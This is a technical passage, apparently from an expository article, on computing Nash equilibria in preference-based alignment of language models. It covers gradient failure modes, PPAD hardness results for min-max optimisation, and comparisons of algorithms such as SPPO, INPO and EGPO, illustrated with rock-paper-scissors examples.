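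Rock, paper, scissors has this form with two features, as in the disc game. If rock, paper and scissors are placed on a circle at 0, 120 and 240 degrees, and φ is the coordinates (cos α, sin α) of the point at angle α, then P(y ≻ y') = 1/2 + sin(α − α')/√3 reproduces the preference table. With reference policy (1/2, 1/4, 1/4) and β = 0.1, the weights θ* = (−0.41, 0.14) give the equilibrium found earlier, (0.350, 0.366, 0.284). With three answers, two weights can represent every policy with positive probabilities. With 1,000 answers on the circle, and 1/√3 replaced by 1/2 to keep the probabilities between 0 and 1, they can't, but they still represent the equilibrium exactly.

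If we remove the second feature, rock has the value 1 and paper and scissors both have −1/2. Every policy in this smaller class plays paper and scissors equally often, so any two of them tie. They differ only in their penalty, so the restricted equilibrium is the reference policy, however small β is. Always playing paper beats the reference policy 62.5% of the time, compared with 53% against the full-space equilibrium at β = 0.1.

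A missing feature can also eliminate the equilibrium, as in the earlier two-token model at β = 0.1, which has one feature although its preferences require two.

With several prompts, the same weights must work for all of them, but φ̄ usually differs between prompts, so W φ̄ / β may differ too. In the two-prompt example with β = 0.1, a feature that indicates only whether the answer is a would need a weight of 4 on prompt 1 and −1 on prompt 2. If the feature is instead 0.4 for a on prompt 1, 0.1 for b on prompt 2 and 0 otherwise, a single weight of 10 gives the full-space equilibrium on both prompts.

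With enough features, this structure can represent any preferences. *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (2024) proves that 2k features are enough for any antisymmetric table for k answers, with a fixed matrix in place of W. For language, k is so large that the theorem helps only if far fewer features are enough. *General Preference Reinforcement Learning* (2026) builds on the same idea with a model that learns each answer's features.

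The form of the preference probability also matters. Lee and colleagues also allow it to be a logistic function of φ(y)ᵀ W φ(y'), which includes Bradley–Terry. An answer's win rate against a policy is then an average of logistic functions, which is generally not linear in the answer's features. For example, suppose three answers have Bradley–Terry scores of 0, 1 and 4. Against a policy that always gives the best answer, they win 1.8%, 4.7% and 50% of the time. If the win rate were linear in the score, the second answer would win about 14% of the time.

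An approximate match still gives a guarantee. Suppose the linear formula is wrong by at most η for every pair of answers, and let π̃ be the equilibrium of the game that uses the formula. This policy is log-linear, and its exploitability over all policies in the true game is at most η. With a KL penalty, it is also at most η²/(2β), because an opponent has to move away from π̃ to exploit the error, and the penalty reduces its gain from moving. For β = 0.1 and η = 0.01, this bound is 0.0005. Lee and colleagues prove a similar quadratic bound for errors in W, which holds for any strongly convex penalty.

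## Why can gradient training miss an equilibrium?

Gradient training can stall at a policy that loses badly, because the payoff can be flat in the network's parameters there. Training can also cycle through policies in the class without converging. Even finding a point that no small change improves is computationally hard in the worst case, and restricting the policy class can turn an easy preference game into such a case. Some methods avoid these problems by using the fact that win rates are linear in the policy's probabilities, but their guarantees require the class to be convex.

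### How the gradient can vanish at a losing policy

Take a single prompt and let the opponent be a frozen copy of the current policy π_θ. Give each answer the penalised win rate

g(y) = P(y ≻ π_θ) − β log(π_θ(y)/π_ref(y)).

Up to a constant, this is the slope of the payoff in the probability of y. By the chain rule, the slope in a parameter θ_k is

Σ_y J(y, k) g(y), where J(y, k) = ∂π_θ(y)/∂θ_k.

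The matrix J is the Jacobian of the network, which records how much each parameter moves each probability.

At the full-space equilibrium of the regularised game, the fixed-point equation makes g equal for all answers. Every parameter slope is then zero, because changes in the probabilities sum to zero. Zero slopes guarantee equal g only if small parameter changes can move the probabilities in every direction that keeps their sum at one. With K answers, this requires J to have rank K − 1. The rank cannot exceed the number of parameters, so a network with a few billion parameters and 10⁵¹ possible answers cannot meet the condition. Its gradient may therefore be zero while some answers have a much higher g than others, although this need not happen for any particular network.

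The rank can also drop at particular parameter values. Suppose a policy chooses between paper and rock, and plays paper with probability σ(ab), where a and b are weights in consecutive layers. The derivatives with respect to a and b are proportional to b and a respectively, so both are zero at a = b = 0. Training stops there, at an even split between paper and rock. Always-paper beats that split 75% of the time, and the class contains policies arbitrarily close to always-paper.

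This point is unstable. From a = b = 0.01, roughly 40 gradient steps of size 1 bring both weights to about 1. Low-rank adapters have the same structure, because they add a product BA to a weight matrix. If B and A both started at zero, neither would receive a gradient, so developers normally set only B to zero and give A random values.

Noise does not always help. Suppose instead that the policy chooses paper with probability σ(max(0, θ)), as with a ReLU unit. For every negative θ, the policy is an even split and the gradient is exactly zero. At θ = −1, only an upward jump of more than 1 would restart training.

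Training can also converge to a bad policy without any drop in rank. In the earlier two-token model, a policy writes H with the same probability q in both positions, and TT acts as rock, mixed answers as paper and HH as scissors. At β = 0.1, self-play from the reference policy raises q from 0.5 to about 0.992 and stops, although always playing rock easily beats the resulting policy. At this policy, the penalised win rates of rock, paper and scissors are about 1.83, 0.36 and 0.37, so a player free to change the probabilities directly would shift towards rock. But a small decrease in q moves probability from scissors almost entirely to paper. The entries of J for rock, paper and scissors are about −0.015, −1.970 and 1.985, and their products with the penalised win rates sum to zero.

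### Softmax gradients fade for rare answers

In a tabular softmax policy, J has rank K − 1 at every finite setting of the scores, so a false stationary point of this kind cannot occur. But the gradient can become too small to use. The slope in the score of answer y is

π(y) [g(y) − ḡ], where ḡ = Σ_y' π(y') g(y').

An answer with probability close to zero therefore has a slope close to zero, however often it would win.

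For example, suppose a policy plays paper with probability 10⁻⁶ and otherwise rock, with no penalty. Paper wins almost every comparison, but the gradient with respect to its score is only 5 × 10⁻⁷. With gradient steps of size 1, the policy needs about a million steps to play paper half the time. In general, the number of steps is about one divided by the starting probability. The number of rounds does not grow in this proportion under Nash-MD's multiplicative update, which adds half the step size to the log-odds of paper each round. At step size 1, it needs 28 rounds.

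A KL penalty favours rare answers, but its effect grows only logarithmically as they become rarer. With β = 0.1 and a uniform reference policy, the penalty raises the gap between the penalised win rates of paper and rock from 0.5 to 1.9, but the gradient is still multiplied by 10⁻⁶. A small gradient is therefore weak evidence that a nearly deterministic policy is close to equilibrium.

### Training that never settles

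The gradient is never zero on the earlier circle of policies. At radius 0.4, when both players use the same angle, the slope of the win rate in θ is 0.139 everywhere, so self-play moves θ around the circle at a constant speed. With a step size of 0.1, one lap takes about 453 steps.

The policy cycles, so comparing it only with recent versions would wrongly suggest steady progress. Each policy beats the one from 113 steps earlier, a quarter turn behind it, 64% of the time. But it ties with the one from 227 steps earlier and beats the one from 340 steps earlier only 36% of the time. The win rate against the current opponent is always one half, so it doesn't reveal the cycling.

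Limiting θ to between 0 and 2π makes training stop, but not at a Nash equilibrium. Training reaches 2π and stays there, because the gradient still points upwards but the limit prevents any further increase. No small allowed change helps either player, so 2π is a first-order equilibrium. However, it loses about 64% to 36% against θ = π/2.

The parameter values θ = 0 and θ = 2π represent the same policy, but only θ = 2π is a first-order equilibrium, because at θ = 0 a small increase in θ is allowed and improves the payoff. Whether a point is a first-order equilibrium can therefore depend on how the parameters represent a policy as well as on the answers the policy gives.

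### PPAD and the difficulty of finding a stopping point

A first-order equilibrium exists when the parameter set is convex and compact and the payoff is smooth, by the earlier argument from Brouwer's theorem. That argument gives no efficient way to find one. The complexity class PPAD describes search problems of this kind, in which a solution always exists but may be hard to find.

Its defining problem is End-of-the-Line, which concerns a network of 2ⁿ points, each with at most one incoming and one outgoing link. Two small circuits compute the points before and after any given point. One known point has an outgoing link but no incoming link, so it starts a path. The path must end because there are finitely many points and it can't revisit any of them. The task is to find an end of some path other than the known start. Following the path works, but with n = 100 it may take about 10³⁰ steps.

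A problem is PPAD-hard if a polynomial-time algorithm for it would give one for End-of-the-Line, and PPAD-complete if it is also in PPAD. Polynomial time means that the number of steps is polynomial in the size of the input. Finding a Nash equilibrium in a general two-player game, where the payoffs need not sum to a constant, is PPAD-complete. *Smooth Nash Equilibria* (2023) notes that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, PPAD-complete problems have no polynomial-time algorithms.

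Daskalakis and colleagues study local min-max problems, where the goal is to find a point at which neither player can gain more than ε by moving at most δ. If the payoff's gradient changes at a rate of at most L, such a point always exists when δ is below √(2ε/L), but finding one is PPAD-complete. They also prove, without relying on unproved assumptions, that an algorithm that can only query the payoff's values and gradients may need a number of queries exponential in the number of variables. When minimising a single function, gradient descent needs a number of queries proportional only to L/ε.

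The theorem's hard cases use joint constraints, which make one player's allowed choices depend on the other's. In a preference game each player chooses its parameters independently, so the theorem does not apply directly. According to *Min-Max Optimization Requires Exponentially Many Queries* (2026), the hardness proof also covers payoffs that are concave for one player, but such problems can be solved with polynomially many queries when the constraints are separate. Bernasconi, Castiglioni and colleagues (2024), in *Improved Hardness Results for Min-Max Optimization with Coupled Constraints*, prove that even bilinear games become PPAD-hard when the two players face different joint constraints.

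For several years, it was unknown whether general games with separate constraints are also hard. Bernasconi and Castiglioni (2026) proved in *The Complexity of Min-Max Optimization with Product Constraints* that they are, even when every variable ranges from 0 to 1. Earlier proofs for other games made one player copy the other, which fails here because the copied player would gain by moving away. Their proof instead encodes a PPAD-hard circuit problem in the game. Where the encoding fails, the two players' choices nearly coincide and give a solution to a second PPAD-hard problem. Every solution of the game therefore solves one of these two problems.

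*Min-Max Optimization Requires Exponentially Many Queries* extends the exponential query bound to separate constraints. *CLS Hardness of 2D Min-Max Optimization with Product Constraints* (2026) concerns two-dimensional problems and a smaller complexity class, CLS, which also captures the difficulty of finding stationary points of a single function to high precision. A grid search quickly finds a rough solution in two dimensions, so only high-precision solutions can be hard to find there.

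### Self-play and symmetric equilibria

These general theorems do not use the fact that in self-play the preference game is symmetric and a developer wants one policy for both players. Anagnostides, Panageas and colleagues (2025) study this case in *The Complexity of Symmetric Equilibria in Min-Max Optimization and Team Zero-Sum Games*, for payoffs with f(x, y) = −f(y, x), a property that the win rate has once 1/2 is subtracted. On a convex and compact set, such a game always has a first-order equilibrium with x = y, but finding one is PPAD-complete, even when the payoff is quadratic and neither player's constraints depend on the other's choice.

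The proof is short. Let R be the payoff matrix of any symmetric two-player game, not necessarily zero-sum. Split it into a symmetric part A = (R + Rᵀ)/2 and an antisymmetric part C = (R − Rᵀ)/2, and define

f(x, y) = ½ yᵀAy − ½ xᵀAx + yᵀCx,

where x and y are lists of probabilities and the player choosing y wants f to be large. The slope in y is Ay + Cx. When x = y this equals (A + C)x = Rx, the list of payoffs that each action earns against x in the original game. A symmetric first-order equilibrium of f is therefore a symmetric Nash equilibrium of R, and finding those is PPAD-hard.

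If both players start from the same point and run the same deterministic algorithm on their own gradients, their choices stay equal at every step. No such algorithm can reliably reach a first-order equilibrium to precision 1/n^c in polynomial time unless every problem in PPAD can be solved in polynomial time. Here n is the number of variables and c is a positive constant. This result applies to simultaneous gradient steps, extragradient and optimistic gradient methods, but not to methods in which the players take turns updating, because their choices can then differ.

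Anagnostides and colleagues also prove that it is NP-hard to decide whether a symmetric game of this kind has a first-order equilibrium in which the two players' choices are far apart.

A corollary extends the hardness to a precision that stays fixed as n grows, where finding a symmetric first-order equilibrium takes about n^(log n) time. It requires a stronger assumption, the Exponential Time Hypothesis for PPAD. This is the assumption that End-of-the-Line with circuits of size n takes 2^Ω̃(n) time, where the tilde omits logarithmic factors in the exponent. *Can Almost Everybody be Almost Happy* (2015) introduced the hypothesis. The corollary follows from a bound for two-player games that Rubinstein (2016) proved under this hypothesis in *Settling the complexity of computing approximate two-player Nash equilibria*.

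The similarly named Exponential Time Hypothesis is about a different problem, the logic puzzle 3-SAT, and it is false. *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) describes the algorithms from OpenAI and Anthropic that refuted it in October 2026. *Simulating Nondeterministic Turing Machines in Subexponential Deterministic Time* (Strassle and Subercaseaux, 2026) gives the running time for 3-SAT as 2^O(n/√log n) when the number of clauses is proportional to n.

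End-of-the-Line can be written as a 3-SAT puzzle of proportional size, so the new algorithms speed it up as well. But they reduce the exponent only by a logarithmic factor, and the tilde means that such factors are ignored. The hypothesis for PPAD therefore still stands in the form that the corollary uses, though it would now be false without the tilde. *Complexity Theory, Game Theory, and Economics* (2018) states a similar bound for two-player games. That bound fails only if End-of-the-Line has an algorithm with an exponent of n^(1−δ) for some fixed δ > 0, which would be a much larger speedup than the new algorithms give.

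The case for the hypothesis is still weaker than it was. Rubinstein supported it with the wide use of the 3-SAT version and with lower bounds for algorithms that treat the circuits as black boxes, and only the second argument remains. The PPAD-completeness results do not depend on either hypothesis.

### Are preference games as hard as the worst case?

Preference games are arguably not worst-case games, because their payoff is bilinear in the two policies. In the function f above, the term yᵀCx corresponds to the win rate, and the terms with A depend on only one player's choice. If A is zero, f describes an ordinary zero-sum game, which linear programming solves in polynomial time. A KL penalty also depends on only one player's choice, but it makes the payoff concave in that player's policy, which keeps the problem tractable. The problem can be hard only if A destroys this concavity.

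Over the full policy space, this reply is correct. For a restricted class it can fail, because shared parameters can reintroduce the terms with A. Suppose every answer consists of two tokens from a vocabulary of n, and a policy draws both independently from the same distribution x. This is the two-token model with a larger vocabulary. Let the preference for answer (i, j) over answer (k, l) be

P((i, j) ≻ (k, l)) = 1/2 + (A_ij − A_kl + 2C_ik)/8.

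If the entries of R lie between −1 and 1, this is always a valid probability, and the probabilities for the two orders of a pair sum to one. The part with A is an ordinary quality score for the whole answer, and the part with C compares only the first tokens. Averaging over the answers of two policies y and x gives a win rate of

P(y ≻ x) = 1/2 + (yᵀAy − xᵀAx + 2yᵀCx)/8 = 1/2 + f(x, y)/4.

A symmetric first-order equilibrium of this preference game is therefore one of f, and finding it is PPAD-hard.

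When all policies are allowed, linear programming can easily find an equilibrium for the same preferences, because there are only n² answers. Restricting policies to a single token distribution makes the problem hard, even though it reduces the number of parameters from about n² to n.

This construction shows that bilinearity alone does not make equilibria easy to find in restricted policy classes. Training on human preferences may not be hard, though, because the difficult matrices encode End-of-the-Line puzzles, and there is no reason to expect human preferences to resemble them. The construction also has no KL penalty. A strong enough penalty can make the payoff concave in the parameters, as it does in the two-token model for β ≥ 3/8.

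### Using the hidden structure

A game with a complicated payoff in the parameters but a simple one in the outputs has hidden structure. The useful form of simplicity here is monotonicity, which extends convexity from single functions to games. Let F(π) be the list of values −g(y) for policy π, so that moving against F raises the payoff. F is monotone if, for any two policies,

Σ_y [F(π)(y) − F(π')(y)] [π(y) − π'(y)] ≥ 0.

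In the preference game, the win rates cancel and the left side equals β[KL(π, π') + KL(π', π)]. The game is therefore strongly monotone when β > 0, meaning that the left side is at least a positive constant μ times the squared Euclidean distance between the policies. Here μ = β works. With no penalty (β = 0), the left side is zero, so the game is monotone but not strongly monotone.

Sakos and colleagues (2023) use this structure in a method called preconditioned hidden gradient descent. It replaces the usual parameter step with

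θ_{t+1} = θ_t − η (JᵀJ)⁺ Jᵀ F(π_t),

where η is the step size and the plus sign denotes a pseudo-inverse, which also works when JᵀJ has no ordinary inverse. For small steps, this moves the outputs in the direction closest to −F that the parameters allow. If the parameters can move the outputs in every direction, the outputs follow −F itself, as if training adjusted them directly. The convergence guarantee requires the singular values of J, which measure how strongly parameter changes move the outputs, to stay between two positive bounds.

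Softmax policies violate the lower bound near the edge of the policy space. When a policy plays paper with probability 10⁻⁶, a step based on the local slope must raise paper's score by 25,000 to increase that probability by 0.025. The slope rises as soon as the score does, so the step overshoots and the policy then plays paper almost always. The step is also impractical to compute for a large network, because with 7 billion parameters JᵀJ has about 5 × 10¹⁹ entries.

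D'Orazio, Vucetic and colleagues (2024), in *Solving Hidden Monotone Variational Inequalities with Surrogate Losses*, avoid that matrix. In each round they compute a target for the outputs, π_t − ηF(π_t), and train the network towards it by reducing the surrogate loss

ℓ_t(θ) = ½ ‖π_θ − [π_t − ηF(π_t)]‖².

Any standard optimiser can do this inner training. D'Orazio and colleagues show that applying one step of Gauss–Newton, a classic method for squared errors, to ℓ_t gives exactly the update of Sakos and colleagues.

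Their convergence theorem has four conditions.

1. The set of outputs that the network can produce, together with its limit points, is convex.
2. The solution lies inside this set and not on its edge.
3. F is strongly monotone with constant μ and changes at a rate of at most L.
4. Each round reduces the part of the surrogate loss that training can remove to at most α² times its starting value, with α < μ/L.

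If η is small enough, the outputs then approach the solution at a geometric rate. The conditions include no explicit lower bound on the singular values of J, but the fourth requires the inner training to succeed.

Games need a stricter limit on α than ordinary minimisation, where any α below 1 is enough. D'Orazio and colleagues give the example of the payoff ½x² + xy − ½y², which one player minimises through x and the other maximises through y. The squared terms pull both players towards the solution at zero, while xy makes them rotate around it. An update that follows only the rotation halves the surrogate loss each round, so α² = 1/2, but it spirals away from the solution for every step size. Here μ = 1 and L = √2, so α is exactly μ/L.

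The permitted α can be very small in a preference game. One example is rock, paper, scissors with a uniform reference policy, β = 0.1, and the class of all policies that give each answer a probability of at least 0.1. Here μ is at least 0.1 and L is at most about 1.87. For one choice of α and η, the theorem guarantees that the squared error shrinks by a factor of 1 − μ²/(5L²) per round. With these values, each round must remove about 99.93% of the removable surrogate loss, and cutting the squared error a hundredfold takes about 8,000 rounds. These are worst-case figures for a game with only three answers.

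These methods do not remove the failures described earlier. At the start of each round, the gradient of ℓ_t is η JᵀF, which is the ordinary self-play gradient apart from its sign and size. A false stationary point, such as a = b = 0 in the two-weight example, is therefore stationary for the surrogate loss too, and a gradient-based optimiser that starts there cannot reduce the loss. In the circle example, the policy class is not convex, so the theorem does not apply. The update of Sakos and colleagues still moves θ round the circle at a constant speed, about six times faster than ordinary gradient steps of the same size.

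D'Orazio and colleagues argue that the convexity condition is realistic for linear models and for networks large enough to fit any outputs on the training data, and leave other classes to future work. For a language model, fitting any outputs would mean setting the probability of every possible answer to each training prompt. The bound L is also a problem, because the slope of the KL term grows like β/π(y), and with 10⁵¹ possible answers at least one must have a probability of 10⁻⁵¹ or less. The permitted α is then so small that the guarantee has no practical value.

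Treating next-token probabilities as the outputs would avoid most of these tiny numbers, but it can destroy monotonicity. A monotone function of a single variable never decreases. In the two-token model without a penalty, F becomes −(1 − 3q + 3q²), which decreases as q rises above 1/2.

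## What is lost when an algorithm proved for tabular policies trains a network?

Convergence proofs for tabular policies assume that every update is exact. A network can only approximate an update, by adjusting its weights on a sample of answers. The result can differ from the exact update because the policy class doesn't contain the updated policy, because training stops too early, or because the sample misses most answers. The tabular proofs don't cover these errors, which can build up from round to round.

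### One update, in a table and in a network

Take mirror descent for the regularised game on a single prompt. With step size η, it replaces the current policy π_t with

π_{t+1}(y) ∝ π_t(y)^(1−ηβ) π_ref(y)^(ηβ) exp(η P(y ≻ π_t)).

Nash-MD differs only in its opponent, which is a mixture of π_t and π_ref instead of π_t itself. In a table of softmax scores, the update is simple arithmetic. Let θ_t be the list of scores and Pπ_t the list of each answer's win rate against π_t. Then

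θ_{t+1} = (1 − ηβ) θ_t + ηβ θ_ref + η Pπ_t.

A network has no separate score for each answer, so training has to treat π_{t+1} as a target and adjust the weights until the network's probabilities come close. Computing the target probabilities requires a normalising constant, a sum over all possible answers, so practical methods avoid computing that constant.

SPPO, which Wu, Sun and colleagues (2024) propose in *Self-Play Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment*, has no KL penalty. Its squared loss pushes each sampled answer towards

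log(π_θ(y)/π_t(y)) = η P(y ≻ π_t) − log Z,

where Z is the normalising constant. SPPO estimates the win rate by comparing several sampled answers with one another, and replaces log Z with η/2. The true value lies between η/2 and η/2 + η²/8, so the replacement is accurate for small steps. For large steps, the target probabilities can add up to much more than one.

INPO, the algorithm of *Iterative Nash Policy Optimization*, compares two answers, so the constant cancels. Let

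f(y) = log π_θ(y) − (1 − ηβ) log π_t(y) − ηβ log π_ref(y).

At the target, f(y) − f(y') equals η times the difference between the two answers' win rates. INPO doesn't have to estimate those win rates. It draws both answers from π_t, asks which one people prefer, and minimises the average of

(f(winner) − f(loser) − η/2)².

This loss and the squared error against the true win rates differ only by a constant. Expanding both squares gives the same quadratic terms and the same linear term, −4η E[f(y)(P(y ≻ π_t) − 1/2)]. The calculation requires two independent draws from π_t, but INPO's experiments draw eight answers and train on the best and worst, selected by a tournament of eleven comparisons.

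### When the class does not contain the target

If the target lies outside the class, training can at best find the closest policy inside it, and which policy is closest depends on the sampled answers. In the earlier log-linear class, rock, paper and scissors have a single feature with values 0, 1 and 2, so a weight of log 2 gives the policy (1/7, 2/7, 4/7). Against this policy, rock wins 64% of the time, paper 29% and scissors 57%. Without a penalty, the target therefore makes rock more likely relative to scissors.

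If the training pairs come from the current policy, the best fit raises the weight by about 0.038η, which makes rock less likely relative to scissors. If the pairs come from a uniform distribution, the best fit lowers the weight by about 0.036η, towards the uniform equilibrium at weight zero.

Both sampling choices fail from some starting points. Sampling from the current policy raises any nonzero weight, so if the weight starts above zero, training drifts towards always playing scissors, which loses to rock every time. Uniform sampling lowers any nonzero weight, so training drifts towards always playing rock if the weight starts below zero. If the policy were a full table, either choice would recover the target exactly.

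The convergence theorem for SPPO excludes this problem by assuming that the policy class can represent every round's target. The realisability assumption of Nan and colleagues also excludes it, except near the equilibrium.

### When training stops before reaching the target

Most of these methods run in rounds, each with an inner minimisation. *Extragradient Preference Optimization (EGPO)* points out that only a few gradient steps on the inner problem are practical, and that the resulting errors accumulate.

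The target policy can be very far from the current one. In one setting, Nan and colleagues run INPO with β = 0.0025 and a step size η of about 133. The first round's target then multiplies the odds of an answer that wins 60% of comparisons, relative to one that wins 50%, by about 600,000. Each round makes one pass over data for 20,000 prompts at a learning rate of 10⁻⁶, which probably leaves the policy far short of such a target.

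Stopping early shortens some changes more than others. In a table with pairs drawn from π_t, the first gradient step on INPO's loss changes the score of answer y in proportion to π_t(y), so common answers approach their targets while rare ones hardly move. Shortening every change by the same factor would do little harm, since it is equivalent to using a smaller η.

### When the sample misses important answers

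Nan and colleagues construct a preference game in which INPO fails because it explores too little, even though the policy class satisfies their realisability assumption. Suppose INPO draws n pairs in each of T rounds. If 4n(T + 1) ≤ δ e^(1/(4β)), then with probability at least 1 − δ the duality gap stays above a fixed constant in every round. For β = 0.01 and δ = 0.01, the condition holds for n(T + 1) up to about 180 million.

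Nan and colleagues' alternative, ENPO, pairs answers from its recent policies with answers from a separate explorer policy. It chooses the explorer whose answers could still reveal the most disagreement between the current policy and another policy in the class, given the data so far. This removes the exponential dependence on 1/β, but finding the explorer requires searching the whole class. For language models, they use a substitute that needs less computation.

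### How the errors build up

For exact mirror-descent updates, *Iterative Nash Policy Optimization* proves that

KL(π*, π_{t+1}) ≤ (1 − ηβ) KL(π*, π_t) + 8C²η²,

where C is a constant that equals 1 for exact updates, as shown below. Now suppose the network finishes the round at π̂ instead of the target π_{t+1}. This changes its divergence from the equilibrium by

KL(π*, π̂) − KL(π*, π_{t+1}) = Σ_y π*(y) log(π_{t+1}(y)/π̂(y)).

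If this change is at most ε in every round, the bound levels off at 8η/β + ε/(ηβ). A smaller η shrinks the first term but enlarges the second, because each round adds a new error and removes only a fraction ηβ of the old ones. The best η gives a bound of about 5.7√ε/β.

At β = 0.1, an ε of 0.01 gives a divergence bound of 5.7, which is useless because the reference policy has a divergence of at most 5. To guarantee a divergence of at most 0.01, ε would have to be about 3 × 10⁻⁸. These are worst-case figures, and errors from different rounds may partly cancel.

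The sum above weights each answer's error by π*, but the training loss weights it by the policy that produced the samples. ε can therefore be large even when the training loss is low, if π* assigns high probability to answers that the current policy rarely gives.

### Seven algorithms compared

The table below compares seven algorithms, ignoring logarithmic factors in the rates. Wu and colleagues note that for language models, the idealised version of SPO (Swamy and colleagues) makes the same multiplicative update as SPPO, but that SPO approximates it with general reinforcement-learning methods instead of a regression. ONPO uses optimistic mirror descent, which predicts the next round's win rates from the last round's.

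MPO, from Wang and colleagues, and COMAL each solve a series of regularised games. After each game, they replace the reference policy with the latest solution, so the final policy approaches the unregularised equilibrium. The rates for ONPO and MPO come from the comparison in *EGPO*. Cai and colleagues list COMAL among the algorithms whose final policy converges, and Tiapkin and colleagues describe the guarantee for such meta-algorithms as asymptotic.

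| Algorithm | Game solved | Which policy converges | Guarantee after T rounds | What the policy class must satisfy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPO | unregularised | average | duality gap of order 1/√T | convex and compact |
| SPPO | unregularised | average | duality gap of order 1/√T | contains every round's target |
| ONPO | unregularised | average | duality gap of order 1/T | contains every round's target |
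| INPO | regularised | final | KL divergence of order 1/T | all policies with the same support as π_ref, with bounded log-ratios to it |
| MPO | regularised | final | KL divergence of order (1 + ηβ)^(−T) | convex and compact |
| MPO | unregularised | final | converges, no rate | convex and compact |
| COMAL | unregularised | final | converges, no rate | contains the equilibrium of each regularised game |
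| EGPO | regularised | final | KL divergence of order (1 − ηβ)^T | tabular softmax |
| EGPO | unregularised | final | duality gap of order 1/T | tabular softmax |

Nobody has shown that a language model of fixed size meets any of the conditions in the last column.

### Does INPO stay near the reference policy?

INPO's theorems assume that log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) stays between −B and B for every policy that training visits. The constant C above is the larger of Bβ and 1. *EGPO* objects that INPO never verifies this assumption, and adds that verifying it is not straightforward.

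For exact updates, a short argument is enough. Write π_t(y) ∝ π_ref(y) exp(v_t(y)), with v_t = 0 at the start. The update becomes

v_{t+1}(y) = (1 − ηβ) v_t(y) + ηβ · P(y ≻ π_t)/β.

This is a weighted average of the old value and a number between 0 and 1/β, so v_t stays in that range as long as ηβ ≤ 1. So B is at most 1/β and C = 1. INPO's bound on the final policy is 32/(β²(T+1)), four times the bound for Nash-MD.

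The argument fails for networks, so the objection still applies to them. Fitting a loss on sampled answers does not control the probabilities of unsampled answers, which may change by any amount. The number of rounds is also a problem. INPO's experiments run for three rounds, after which the bound at β = 0.1 would be 800.

Without a penalty, even exact updates can move the policy far from the reference policy, because v_t can grow by up to η in each round. *RSPO* (2025) raises this concern about SPPO. A policy that drifts away may learn to exploit the preference model's errors on unfamiliar answers.

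### EGPO's two half-steps

EGPO updates a table of scores twice in each round:

θ_{t+1/2} = (1 − ηβ) θ_t + ηβ (θ_ref + Pπ_t/β),

θ_{t+1} = (1 − ηβ) θ_t + ηβ (θ_ref + Pπ_{t+1/2}/β).

The first line is the mirror-descent update. The second starts again from θ_t but uses win rates against the half-step policy, so the policy responds to an estimate of its opponent's next policy. For example, in rock-paper-scissors with a uniform reference policy, β = 0.01 and η = 1, each mirror-descent update close to the equilibrium increases the distance from it by about 3%, so the policy spirals outwards. Each EGPO round reduces the distance by about 5%.

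For exact updates the theorem is

KL(π*, π_T) ≤ (1 − ηβ)^T KL(π*, π_0).

The proof subtracts the equilibrium's fixed-point equation from the second half-step and multiplies the result by π_{t+1/2} − π*. The win rates then contribute (π_{t+1/2} − π*)ᵀ P (π_{t+1/2} − π*), which is zero because the preference probabilities for the two orders of a pair sum to one. What remains is a set of KL divergences and one error term,

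η (π_{t+1} − π_{t+1/2})ᵀ P (π_{t+1/2} − π_t).

If η is small enough, the divergences outweigh this term.

The theorem requires η ≤ 1/(β + 2K + 1), where K is the number of answers. With β = 0.1 and the largest allowed η, reducing the convergence bound by a factor of 100 takes 325 rounds for three answers and about 92,000 for a thousand.

For exact updates, this dependence on K is avoidable because it comes from a loose estimate of the error term. Every preference probability is within 1/2 of 1/2, so the term is at most η/2 times the product of two L1 distances. With this tighter bound and Pinsker's inequality, the same proof gives the same rate for any η up to 1/(β + 1/2), whatever K is. At β = 0.1, the largest such η gives a hundredfold cut in 26 rounds.

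EGPO's theorem also allows for noisy estimates of the win rates. The errors must average zero given the current policy, be independent across answers, and have tails no heavier than those of a normal distribution with variance σ². The noise does not change the factor (1 − ηβ)^T, but it adds a constant to each bound:

- 4σ² log(3K)/β for the expected value of KL(π*, π_T)
- 8σ² log(3K)/(ηβ²) for the expected value of KL(π_T, π*)

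For three answers, β = 0.1 and 100 comparisons per answer, σ² is 0.0025 and the first constant is 0.22. With the largest η the theorem allows, the second constant is about 31, and reducing it to 0.1 would take about 31,000 comparisons per answer in each half-step. The theorem does not cover errors caused by a target outside the class or an unfinished fit, because those errors need not average to zero.

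### Replacing the inner loop with one gradient step

EGPO avoids the inner minimisation by using an online version of the IPO loss. Let s be the distribution that produces pairs of answers and μ the policy that serves as the opponent. The loss is

L(θ) = E_{(y,y')∼s} [ ( log (π_θ(y) π_ref(y')) / (π_θ(y') π_ref(y)) − [P(y ≻ μ) − P(y' ≻ μ)]/β )² ].

The method is online when s or μ comes from the current policy. Gradients treat both as fixed.

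For a tabular softmax policy, the normalising constants cancel and the expression inside the square is d(y) − d(y'), where

d = θ − θ_ref − Pμ/β.

Let 1_y be the list with a one in position y and zeros elsewhere, so that d(y) − d(y') = (1_y − 1_y')ᵀ d. Differentiating the square gives

∇L = 2Σ(θ − θ_ref − Pμ/β), where Σ = E_s[(1_y − 1_y')(1_y − 1_y')ᵀ].

If s draws both answers independently and uniformly from the K possible ones, Σ has diagonal entries 2/K − 2/K² and all its other entries are −2/K². The gradient is then

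∇L = (4/K)(d − d̄),

where d̄ is the average entry of d. Adding the same number to every score leaves the policy unchanged, so d̄ has no effect. A gradient step of size ηβK/4 therefore gives

θ − ηβ(θ − θ_ref − Pμ/β) = (1 − ηβ)θ + ηβ(θ_ref + Pμ/β).

This is the first half-step when μ = π_t, the second when μ = π_{t+1/2}, and the Nash-MD update when μ is Nash-MD's mixture of π_t and π_ref. Training doesn't need accurate win rates either, because comparing both y and y' with a single answer drawn from μ gives the correct gradient on average.

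Tiapkin and colleagues object that uniform sampling is impractical when the answers are sentences. Nearly every string of random tokens is meaningless, so comparing them is of little use. For ten-token answers, the factor K/4 in the step size would also exceed 10⁵⁰.

In its language-model experiments, *EGPO* instead samples from the current policy at temperature 2, choosing each token from the ten most likely. This leaves about 10¹⁰ possible ten-token answers, but they are not equally likely. Temperature 2 takes the square root of the odds between two tokens, so if one was 100 times as likely as the other, it is still 10 times as likely.

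With a tabular policy, uneven sampling changes how fast each score moves but not the solution, provided every answer has some chance of being sampled. With a restricted class, uneven sampling can also change where training ends, as in the one-feature example above.

Even perfectly uniform sampling would not reproduce the tabular update in a network. Let A be the matrix of derivatives of the answers' log-probabilities with respect to the parameters. A small gradient step of size γ changes the log-probabilities by about −γAAᵀ(4/K)(d − d̄). To match the tabular update, AAᵀ would have to multiply d − d̄ by a constant. In general it does not, because the answers share parameters, so correcting one answer's log-probability also changes those of other answers.

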